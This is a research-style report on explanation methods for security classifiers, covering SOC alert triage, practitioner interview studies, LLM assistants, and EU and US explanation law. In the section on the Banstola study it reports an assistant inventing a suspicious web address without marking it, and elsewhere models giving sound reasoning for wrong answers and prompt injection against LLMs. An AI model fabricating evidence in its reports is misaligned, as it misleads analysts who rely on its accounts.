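# Explaining Security Classifiers: What Users Need and How Well Explanation Methods Provide It

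## Security classifiers and what it means to explain one

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an item, such as a file, a network connection or a piece of code, as malicious or benign, or by type of attack. Developers train it on past items with known labels, and it then labels new ones. Antivirus products use such models alongside older techniques, chiefly signatures (patterns that match known malware) and hand-written rules of thumb. The output is normally a label and a number, without reasons. Most modern classifiers consist of thousands or millions of numbers that interact in ways no person can follow, so nobody can find the reasons by reading the model. Explanation methods are meant to supply those reasons.

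### From a file to an analyst's desk

Most classifiers that check a file, such as a PDF an employee receives by email, work from a list of features that software extracts from it. Each feature is a measured property of the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and the code for extracting their features. The code produces 2,568 numbers for a Windows program and 696 for a PDF. The numbers for a PDF cover the file's size, how random its bytes look, how often each byte value occurs, and which telltale strings of text appear in it.

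The classifier then turns the 696 numbers into one score. The one that Joyce and colleagues trained is a collection of decision trees, which are small flow charts of yes/no tests on the features. Training adds one tree in each of 500 rounds, and each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each tree has up to 64 end points, so the model can have 32,000. A file's score is the sum of the values at one end point from each tree. Anyone can read a single tree, but nobody can follow how all 500 combine to produce a score.

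To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. Across all file types, the classifier in *EMBER2024* catches 94.48% of malicious test files at the threshold where it flags 1% of harmless ones.

The flag becomes an alert and goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. A central log system there collects it with the alerts from every other tool. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do triage, quickly sorting alerts into those to investigate and those to dismiss. Tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 passes up, and tier 3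 analysts hunt for hidden attackers and do forensics. The tier 1 analyst may see little more of the PDF than a file name, a machine and a score.

### False positives and false negatives

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a malicious one through.

One false positive takes only a few minutes to check, but there are many of them. If a company scans 100,000 files a day, ten of them malicious, a classifier as good as the one above catches nine of the ten and also flags about 1,000 harmless files. An analyst who opens one of these alerts at random has less than a 1% chance of finding malware. Better classifiers reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because attacks are so rare among the inputs they examine. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

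Real alert queues look much like the imaginary one. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected over four years by the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. A rule engine, not a trained model, generated the alerts, but the analysts' problem is the same. The system raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, although from 2020 a router dealt with some of them automatically. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The centre's network is unusually open, and Yang and colleagues do not expect the figures to apply to every other SOC.

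The rest included real attacks that failed (at least 27%) and what analysts call benign triggers (another 49%). *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study based on interviews with 21 SOC practitioners, separates benign triggers from false alarms, in which no security event took place. In a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system depends on. Explaining why the tool fired can expose a false alarm, but it helps much less with the Java alert, where the tool was right and the missing information is about the organisation.

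Too many false positives can also lead to a missed attack. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, whose new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm. The SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action, and the attackers stole customers' card data. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because SOCs that see many false alarms do not trust a tool to act alone.

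False negatives are harder to count, since nobody gets an alert about them. Of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert log, four were undetectable from the network alerts. According to Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)*, attackers had been using an unknown flaw in Adobe's PDF reader since at least November 2025. When a victim opened a malicious PDF, it ran disguised JavaScript that gathered details of the computer and sent them to the attackers' server, which could send back further attacks. In late March 2026 someone submitted a copy to EXPMON, a system for detecting malicious files. Only 13 of 64 antivirus engines flagged it at that point (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PDF reveals active Adobe Reader zero-day in the wild*). EXPMON marked it for manual review, and a researcher then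 worked out what it did.

Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of any single missed file, but it shows why operators set thresholds low and accept the large number of alerts that result.

### What is different about security

Researchers developed many explanation methods for image recognition. An explanation there can be a coloured overlay, and a viewer can see at once whether it highlights the dog or the grass behind it. Security classifiers take tables of measurements, program code or logs as input. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, point out that an analyst can take in a whole image but cannot go through a large set of features. One of the Android malware detectors they studied reads a program instruction by instruction,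 and its largest inputs have more than 500,000 features.

Size is not the only difficulty. In *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) observe that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring instructions in a program may be unrelated because programs jump from place to place as they run. A highlighted stretch of code can therefore be meaningless without another stretch far away. Checking the highlighted code is also slow. They report that an experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to take one program apart in detail, and that skilled experts sometimes still disagree about the right label.

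The files a classifier receives also change over time, as new malware and new versions of ordinary software appear daily. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It still performed well overall but did noticeably worse on malware families that first appeared after training. An explanation describes one version of a model and can become outdated when the model is retrained.

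Some of the change is deliberate. Malware authors test their files against detectors, disguise their code, and pad files with junk to make them too big to analyse. *EMBER2024* includes a set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product caught at first. Given one ordinary malicious PDF and one harmless one, the PDF classifier scores the malicious one higher 99.1% of the time. With malicious PDFs from this set, that falls to 90.7%. Attackers also have reason to interfere with explanations. Warnecke and colleagues warn that an attacker could submit files built to mislead an explanation method, break it or slow it down, which is rarely a concern in tasks such as sorting personal photographs.

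### What counts as an explanation

Warnecke and colleagues define an explanation for neural networks, but their definition works equally well for other classifiers. The classifier takes an item, represented as a list of k feature values x = (x₁, …, xₖ), and makes a prediction f(x). An explanation of that prediction is a list of the same length, r = (r₁, …, rₖ), in which rᵢ is the relevance of feature i to the prediction. Features with positive values of rᵢ counted towards the prediction, and those with negative values counted against it. This kind of explanation is usually called a feature attribution. One system that Warnecke and colleagues tested classifies PDFs using 135 features, so each explanation consists of 135 numbers.

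This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. An explanation in this sense covers one prediction and describes the classifier rather than the file, so an explanation of a wrong decision can be correct, and is often useful. The definition also specifies only the form of an explanation. Any list of 135 numbers satisfies it, even a random one, and it includes no rule for computing good ones. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reflects what the classifier actually used, and much of the research is about how to measure it.

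A feature attribution is normally a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision without changing the classifier. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, whose own working can serve as the explanation. The fidelity of that explanation is not in doubt, because it doesn't depend on a second method that could misrepresent the model. An interpretable model may be less accurate, though how often that happens is disputed.

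Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the classifier flagged a particular PDF. A global explanation covers the classifier's overall behaviour, including what it generally looks for in PDFs. An analyst investigating an alert mostly needs local explanations, while a developer deciding whether to release the classifier also needs global ones. Warnecke and colleagues consider only local explanations because they judged that working out a neural network's entire decision process was not yet feasible.

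### A classifier with three features

The differences are easier to see in a classifier small enough to work out by hand. This invented one looks at three yes/no features of a PDF, each worth 1 if present and 0 if not:

- J: the file contains JavaScript.
- A: the file contains an action that runs when someone opens it.
- N: the file names an author.

Real detectors use similar features. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) attributes the vast majority of PDF malware to embedded JavaScript. *Analysing Suspicious PDF files*, a guide from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, lists JavaScript and automatic actions as reasons for suspicion. *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* (2023) includes the length of the author field among the features it describes.

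The classifier computes

score = 0.1 + 0.3J + 0.1A + 0.4JA − 0.05N

and flags any file that scores above 0.5. The term 0.4JA counts only when JavaScript and an opening action are both present. On its own an opening action means little: Stevens (2019), in *Analysis of PDFs Created with OpenOffice/LibreOffice*, explains that those two office programs typically add one just to display the first page. Together with JavaScript it may mean that the script starts as soon as the victim opens the file. With three features there are only eight possible files.

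| JavaScript (J) | Opening action (A) | Score without author name | Score with author name |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| yes | no | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Now take a file with all three features. It scores 0.85 and the classifier flags it. Why?

One way to answer is to divide the score among the features. A file with none of the features scores 0.1, so the features must account for the remaining 0.75 of this file's 0.85. Removing the JavaScript lowers the score by 0.70, removing only the opening action lowers it by 0.50, and removing only the author name raises it by 0.05. But 0.70 plus 0.50 minus 0.05 is 1.15, not 0.75, because the sum counts the 0.4 for the combination of JavaScript and opening action twice, once under each feature. The relevance list should count it once, but the formula does not determine how much of it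 belongs to J and how much to A. Feature attribution methods differ partly in how they divide it.

Someone else might want to know what change would have let the file through. Removing either the JavaScript or the opening action would have been enough, while changing the author name would have made no difference. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Another person might ask how the classifier behaves in general. It flags a PDF exactly when JavaScript and an opening action occur together, and this rule covers all eight files. The author name is somewhat relevant to the score but not to the decision, because it changes every score by 0.05 without moving any across the threshold.

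A developer might ask why an author name lowers the score at all. The answer lies in the training data, which the formula doesn't show. Perhaps harmless files in that data named an author more often than malicious ones did. If so, attackers can easily lower a file's score by adding a name.

The analyst probably wants to know whether the file is dangerous, which is yet another question. An order form made in LibreOffice might have the usual action to show the first page, an author name, and a harmless script that adds up a column. It would also have all three features and score 0.85. Any explanation that depends only on the classifier and its three inputs will be identical for the order form and for a real attack with the same features. The analyst has to read the script to tell them apart.

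### Why compare with medicine

Doctors who work with classifiers are in a similar position to SOC analysts. A model scores a scan or a patient record, someone has set a threshold, and an expert who answers for the outcome must accept or overrule the result, knowing that false alarms and misses both do harm. Researchers have applied the same explanation methods in both fields but have tested them on far more clinicians than security analysts, so medicine can supply evidence where security has little. However, according to Raff and colleagues, a radiologist spends between one and sixteen minutes on a scan, while analysing a program takes hours or weeks, so a doctor can check a highlighted region much faster than an analyst can check a highlighted feature. Diseases and scanners also change, but not in order to evade detection, whereas attackers alter their programs to do so. Explanations can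 probably help more easily in medicine than in security, so good results there may not carry over.

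## What security staff need from an explanation

An analyst, a developer and a customer whose order form was blocked can have different questions about the same flagged PDF. General accounts of explainable AI group people by what they need explained. Interviews with security staff show which needs come up at work, and several have little to do with the classifier.

### General accounts of who wants explanations

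*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four communities by their motives. Developers want to test and debug a system. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, a group that includes lawyers, journalists and policymakers, want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. The user community is broad. In the paper's example of an insurer that prices policies with an AI tool, it includes the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients.

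Preece and colleagues add a distinction from software engineering between verification (did the engineers build the system right?) and validation (did they build the right system?). Developers and theorists lean towards verification, so they value explanations of a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, and post-hoc explanations such as similar past examples often suit them better. Preece and colleagues concede that this over-generalises, and observe that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explanation, while users generally do not contribute to it.

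The engineering association IEEE has a transparency standard, P7001, with five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its scale for end users, which starts at 0 for no transparency:

- Level 1: general information on how the system works.
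- Level 2: the same information in interactive form.
- Level 3: answers to "why?" questions about particular cases.
- Level 4: answers to "what if?" questions.
- Level 5: continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

On this scale, a tool that lists the relevance of each feature in a flagged PDF could reach level 3. If it could also calculate what the file's score would be without the JavaScript, it could reach level 4. Staff would not be able to tell from an explanation at either level whether the file is dangerous.

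People also move between groups. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which participants took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles not their own. SOC staff probably do this too, since a senior analyst may hunt for attackers and refine the detection rules in the same week. None of these groupings is specific to security, so they are more useful as a checklist than as evidence of what SOC staff want.

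### Interviews with 18 practitioners

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, recruited between November 2021 and September 2022, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Seven were managers, three engineers, three researchers and two developers. One was a penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Only two had the job title of security analyst, so the study provides less evidence about triage than its size suggests.

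The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

| Kind of explanation | Example | Thought it would help (of 18) | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The file contacts servers known to control malware | 15 | 7 |
| Prediction confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 14 | 6 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 |
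| Highlighted history | The file appeared in these earlier attacks | 16 | 2 |

Participants approved of all four about equally, so their approval hardly distinguishes between them. They were also mostly judging ideas they had not seen in practice, since only three had seen highlighted features in a security tool before, and seven had seen confidence scores. Two participants thought none of the four would meet their needs.

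The participants' purposes distinguish the four types of explanation much better. Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct. For a developer, that means seeing whether it learned the intended features, and for an analyst, deciding whether to follow up a particular alert. Vendors of detection tools wanted evidence to show their customers. Nine participants wanted to understand the security event. Five of them would use similar examples for this and five would use highlighted features or history, but nobody mentioned confidence scores, which don't show what a file does or who sent it.

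Opinions on confidence scores also depended on the decision at hand. A score can help staff choose which alerts to investigate first, but it doesn't settle whether a particular alert is a real threat. One manager would set a policy that staff investigate anything below 70% by hand, and liked having a number that business people understand. A researcher said that security people get nervous at a figure like 72% because they want to be either right or wrong.

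Most of the other requests were for context. One manager expected attackers who had succeeded once to try something similar again, so a matching past case could show analysts what comes next and which response worked. The same manager wanted only cases from the past 90 to 120 days. A developer wanted cases from the customer's own environment, because examples from everywhere had confused people. Similar files with different verdicts would also be useful, because they point to either a fault in the model or an earlier attack that got through. Other participants asked for timelines, questions and answers in ordinary language, and a record of how experienced colleagues had ranked the same alert. A researcher who retrains models wanted to see what had changed between versions, for clues about how attackers were changing.

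Participants disagreed about whether the tool should recommend next steps. Some wanted it to name the addresses and ports to block. But the manager who described this wish also called it risky because a wrong instruction can do more damage than a wrong explanation. Another manager's SOC already had playbooks, which are approved procedures for each type of event, and advice from a tool could contradict them.

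The participants also worried that explanations might be wrong or too long. An engineer described an analyst who reads a wrong explanation, dismisses a real attack as a false positive and learns of the mistake later. An analyst suggested warning users that the tool can be wrong and showing them any signals that conflict with its verdict. One manager said that everyone investigates before reacting anyway. An explanation that doesn't shorten the investigation therefore only adds to their reading.

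Mink and colleagues conclude that most participants saw poor effectiveness, especially too many false positives, as a key obstacle to adopting machine learning, whereas researchers usually blame the lack of explanations. One manager said customers throw out a tool as soon as its false positives annoy them. Participants tolerated false negatives more readily because every tool has them and another tool may catch what the first one missed.

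The counts are less clear-cut, since ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing tools and ten named usability, which includes understanding a tool's output. One developer said that statistical detectors sell less well than signatures because people can't explain them. Explanations probably can't make up for too many false alarms, but they may affect which of the remaining tools staff choose.

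Alerts from hand-written rules were not always easy to understand either. One manager described staff who could not interpret an alert and went looking for the person who had written the signature. Rules are easiest for their author to understand, which also limits how much an interpretable model can help a SOC.

### What changed with language-model assistants

Mink and colleagues finished recruiting before ChatGPT came out. Explanations in ordinary words have since become easy to produce, and checking them is the harder part.

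Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24, some of whom judged explanations written by a GPT model. They report few figures from the survey, so most of the evidence comes from the interviews. The interviewees were the kind of staff the earlier study mostly missed: nine tier 1 analysts, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3.

During triage, these analysts wanted a short summary, the indicators that revealed the attack (such as a known malicious domain) and the next step. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or measures of uncertainty, and one ignored long explanations. Tier 2 analysts preferred explanations that linked alerts across systems. Tier 3 analysts wanted to examine the model's internal workings and follow its behaviour over time. Senior staff and report writers also needed a record of which model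 version produced each explanation, and when.

The request for linked alerts shows a limit of feature attribution. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, a computer logs a failed password for the user "admin" at 10:41. A minute later the same user switches to the account with full control of the machine, and a minute after that the machine connects to an outside address. An attribution for the first alert highlights words such as "failed password", but the analyst needs to know that, together, the three events may mean someone guessed a password, took over the machine and started to send data out.

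Context mattered here too. One manager wanted to know which logs or past incidents a 92% confidence score was based on. An analyst complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it protected. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues similarly list poor integration with other tools, and formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with, among the most persistent barriers to explanations in SOCs. They see language models as a natural way to close this gap, because the models can translate a list of feature values into analysts' terms.

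Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail, then falls as more is added. They based it on interview remarks scored for trust and complexity, so it summarises opinions, not analysts' behaviour. The best amount of detail probably depends on experience. For SOCs with experienced analysts, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends detailed explanations that users can manipulate, such as counterfactuals.

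Analysts can now ask a chatbot for explanations instead of waiting for a vendor to build them into a product. In a ten-month study by Singh and colleagues, 45 analysts with access to GPT-4 used it mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system records, and rarely to make decisions for them (cited in Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*). Requests to explain a command made up 31% of the queries (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*). These questions are about the event, so a language model can attempt to answer them without access to the classifier that raised the alert.

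Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many wanted an assistant to give its reasoning and sources so they could verify its assessments. Others doubted that this would protect them. An analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable. An engineer had seen models give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, which can make people trust the error more.

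Participants considered over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, the most serious of five risks that the interviewers presented. The interviewers may have made the risk seem larger by naming it, but a few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output themselves. They blamed time pressure, tiredness and habit. One manager predicted that staff would keep skipping reviews because the output is usually fine, until the model made most of the decisions without anyone having agreed to that.

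The staff with most to gain from an explanation may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. Senior analysts interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues thought that explanations would help newcomers most, almost like a colleague talking to them. Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, and participants also saw newcomers as the most ready to trust it.

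Practitioners' main fear has also shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most of the participants wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people, whereas Mink and colleagues' participants would have dropped a tool for its false positives. The two groups were discussing different tools. Another detector may still catch an attack that one detector misses, but an assistant that wrongly explains an alert away cancels a correct warning from another tool. False alarms still occur, and one manager's language model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft.

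*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) gives evidence of what analysts do with an assistant's explanations on real alerts. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an assistant that looks up addresses, searches the logs and drafts the report that closes a ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

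At first the assistant described its lookup results in text. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not rely on them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used the assistant on three tickets in more than four weeks. The students then made the software attach a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup, which the language model could not invent. Analysts used the assistant on another 105 tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of them. There was no control group, and the students also made other changes, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase. They are a plausible cause, though, because these analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports.

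The analysts reused all or part of the draft text in 91% of tickets but agreed with the draft's verdict in only 67%. The drafts also recommended actions, which practitioners in the earlier interviews had asked for. Of the 70 drafts with an uncertain or malicious verdict, analysts deleted the recommendation from 34. Often they knew something that the assistant could not look up. In 15 tickets, the assistant gave an uncertain verdict on a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, and the analysts closed them as harmless because students on a university network routinely set up such services.

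Across all 108 tickets, analysts asked for raw evidence on six and for an explanation on one. They had less need to ask because the screen already showed every step of the assistant's work. In one case, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and nothing in the draft marked it as invented. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

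### Needs by user

The table summarizes these findings. For triage, analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study estimated that an ordinary ticket took 8 to 20 minutes without the assistant. The investigator's time includes the hours to weeks that Raff and colleagues give for taking one program apart. For developers, the only guide is a manager in Mink and colleagues' study who expected a model to last three to six months. None of the studies timed managers or customers.

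| User | Question asked | Form of answer | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage analyst | Is this real, and should I pass it up? | A line or two on why the tool fired, known indicators of attack, evidence to check at a glance, facts about the machine and its owner | 8 to 20 minutes |
| Investigator | What happened, in what order, and what else did the attacker reach? | A timeline that links alerts, raw logs, similar past cases and how colleagues handled them | Hours to weeks |
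| Model developer | Did the model learn the right features, and why did it get this file wrong? | Feature attributions, similar files with conflicting verdicts, changes between versions | Up to the next retraining, perhaps three to six months |
| Manager | How sure is the tool, and who answers for a mistake? | Confidence scores with a threshold for manual checks, summary charts, a record of the model version | No figure |
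| Customer | Why did you block this, and why should I believe you? | Plain-language evidence from the customer's own network, without sensitive details | No figure |

Only the developer mainly needs information about the classifier, which a feature attribution provides directly. For a triage analyst, the attribution at best shows which part of the file or log to check first.

### Explaining without helping attackers

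Suppose a mail filter uses the three-feature PDF classifier from the previous section and blocks a supplier's order form. The most useful explanation for the supplier is that the form will get through if they remove the action that runs when someone opens it. An attacker could use the same explanation to get malware through the filter, by keeping the malicious script and persuading the victim to start it with a click.

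The general frameworks have no separate category for this reader. In earlier work that Preece and colleagues draw on, a "decision subject" is anyone affected by a decision someone makes using the system's output. Both the supplier and the attacker fit that description.

Only four of the 18 practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study named resistance to attack as a factor in choosing tools. One researcher pointed out that attackers can work out a filter's rules by sending it a lot of traffic. A detailed explanation would save them much of that effort. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' later interviews seemed more concerned about attacks, at least on language models. Many brought them up unprompted, including instructions hidden in the text that a model reads.

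A manager told Mink and colleagues that explanations for customers could also reveal a company's intellectual property to competitors. The manager proposed redacting explanations so that customers learn the general idea without the details, and showing more to customers the company trusts more.

Banstola and colleagues faced the same choice when they published, and they released neither the assistant's code nor its instructions. The instructions list which sources the SOC consults for each type of alert, what evidence is enough and when an analyst stops looking. An attacker could use them to find the SOC's blind spots. But without the code and instructions, other researchers cannot rebuild the assistant and test it.

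Graded access also matters inside a SOC, where staff at different levels may see different data. Rastogi and colleagues propose a system that checks an analyst's role and permissions before it assembles an explanation. An assistant that gathers context from many sources would need such a check, because it can otherwise reveal records that its user could not open directly. A security tester in Thurner and colleagues' study found a badly configured Microsoft Copilot that gave access to all employees' salaries. Firms that run SOCs for several customers must also keep each customer's data separate. One such firm gives each customer its own server, which prevents leaks but would also stop an assistant from citing a similar attack on another customer.

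Both remedies have a drawback, because the details that help an attacker are often the ones an honest reader needs to check an explanation. If the mail filter reports to the supplier only that the form has "active content", the supplier learns little about what to change. Graded access should work better for employees than for the public, because the organisation knows its employees' identities and roles, whereas a malware author can become a customer. Neither Mink and colleagues nor Rastogi and colleagues tested how much detail an explanation can lose before it stops being useful.

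## What the law requires to be explained

Vendors mostly choose how much their classifiers explain, but the law sometimes requires an explanation. A bank's fraud model might block a customer's account, a mail filter might quarantine a file, and a program that reads X-rays might flag a patient's scan. All three decisions could come with the same kind of explanation, a list of feature weights, but whether anyone is entitled to it and whether it would be enough depend on the case.

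### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. It is also high-risk if it is a product covered by a product safety law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment.

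The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

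An ordinary company's malware classifier does not fit any use in Annex III. The nearest entry is point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure: digital networks, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Recital 55 of the 2024 Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. However, recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and the Digital Omnibus now defines a safety component to include one whose failure endangers people or property. A detector that could stop a water plant's pumps by quarantining the wrong file might therefore arguably count as a safety component. A tool that monitors employees for signs of data theft is more likely to count as high-risk, because point 4 covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

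Point 5 of Annex III covers systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, but explicitly exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The model a bank uses to decide on loans is therefore high-risk, but the one it uses to block accounts for suspected fraud is not, even when both assess the same customer. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the amendment left the substance of Annex III unchanged.

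Medical devices remain in Annex I of the AI Act, and software that reads scans will normally need an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk. The exact requirements for this software are not yet settled. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including those on transparency and human oversight.

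### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 require

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions to the deployer must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known circumstances that could make it dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical capability to provide information that helps explain the output. A provider whose product has no explanation feature can argue that this item does not apply, though the general duty of transparency still does. Article 13 does not specify an explanation method or a minimum fidelity for explanations.

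The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on what a machine recommends. An explanation that makes them more confident in wrong outputs would work against this requirement, even if it helped them interpret the system.

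Neither article gives anything to the bank customer or the patient. Article 86 does, but only for some systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if:

- the deployer made a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one under point 2;
- the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way; and
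- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". This differs from explaining the classifier. For example, a bank might have to explain that a model scored the application, that a loan officer reviewed the score, and that the decision was based mainly on the applicant's existing debts. A list of the model's weights would omit the loan officer's review.

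Applied to four kinds of system, the articles give this result:

| System | High-risk? | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Yes, under Annex III | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Bank fraud detection | No | No | No |
| Malware classifier | Normally no | Normally no | No |
| Scan reader | Normally yes, under Annex I | From 2 August 2028, unless the Commission limits them | No |

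The start date of Article 86 is less clear than it appears in the table. The amendment postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set duties for them. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the Future of Life Institute gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so the right to an explanation probably covers no systems before then. Even afterwards, a bank that keeps an old scoring model without significant changes may not have to explain its decisions under Article 86.

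The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations of AI decisions to let people challenge those decisions effectively. According to an opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will probably have limited effect because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person plays a real part, since the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

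### The GDPR right and the *Dun & Bradstreet* case

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company appealed, citing trade secrets. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", which the court considered too little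 for her to understand the result. The information she received also suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce it because it thought the company had done enough. CK went to court again. The court's expert listed what the company should hand over: her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the year around her own assessment, so that CK could check this information.

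The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the model is complex.

Under the judgment, the Austrian court could, for example, accept as sufficient an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU did not make it compulsory, and CK cannot easily check that such an account is true, a problem the expert's package was meant to address. However, if the phone operator received a different assessment from the one CK was shown, the company must explain how it reached the assessment it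 gave the operator.

The CJEU ruled out both automatic disclosure of trade secrets and automatic refusal to disclose them. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and can order full or partial disclosure to the customer. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a general rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

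A bank's fraud team would also object that a precise explanation helps fraudsters. The judgment does not address this objection, but the GDPR lets governments restrict these rights by law to prevent or detect crime, so whether a bank can withhold such an explanation may depend on national legislation.

### The American test of independent review

In the United States, software for doctors can avoid regulation partly by explaining itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that supports diagnosis and treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

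1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it.

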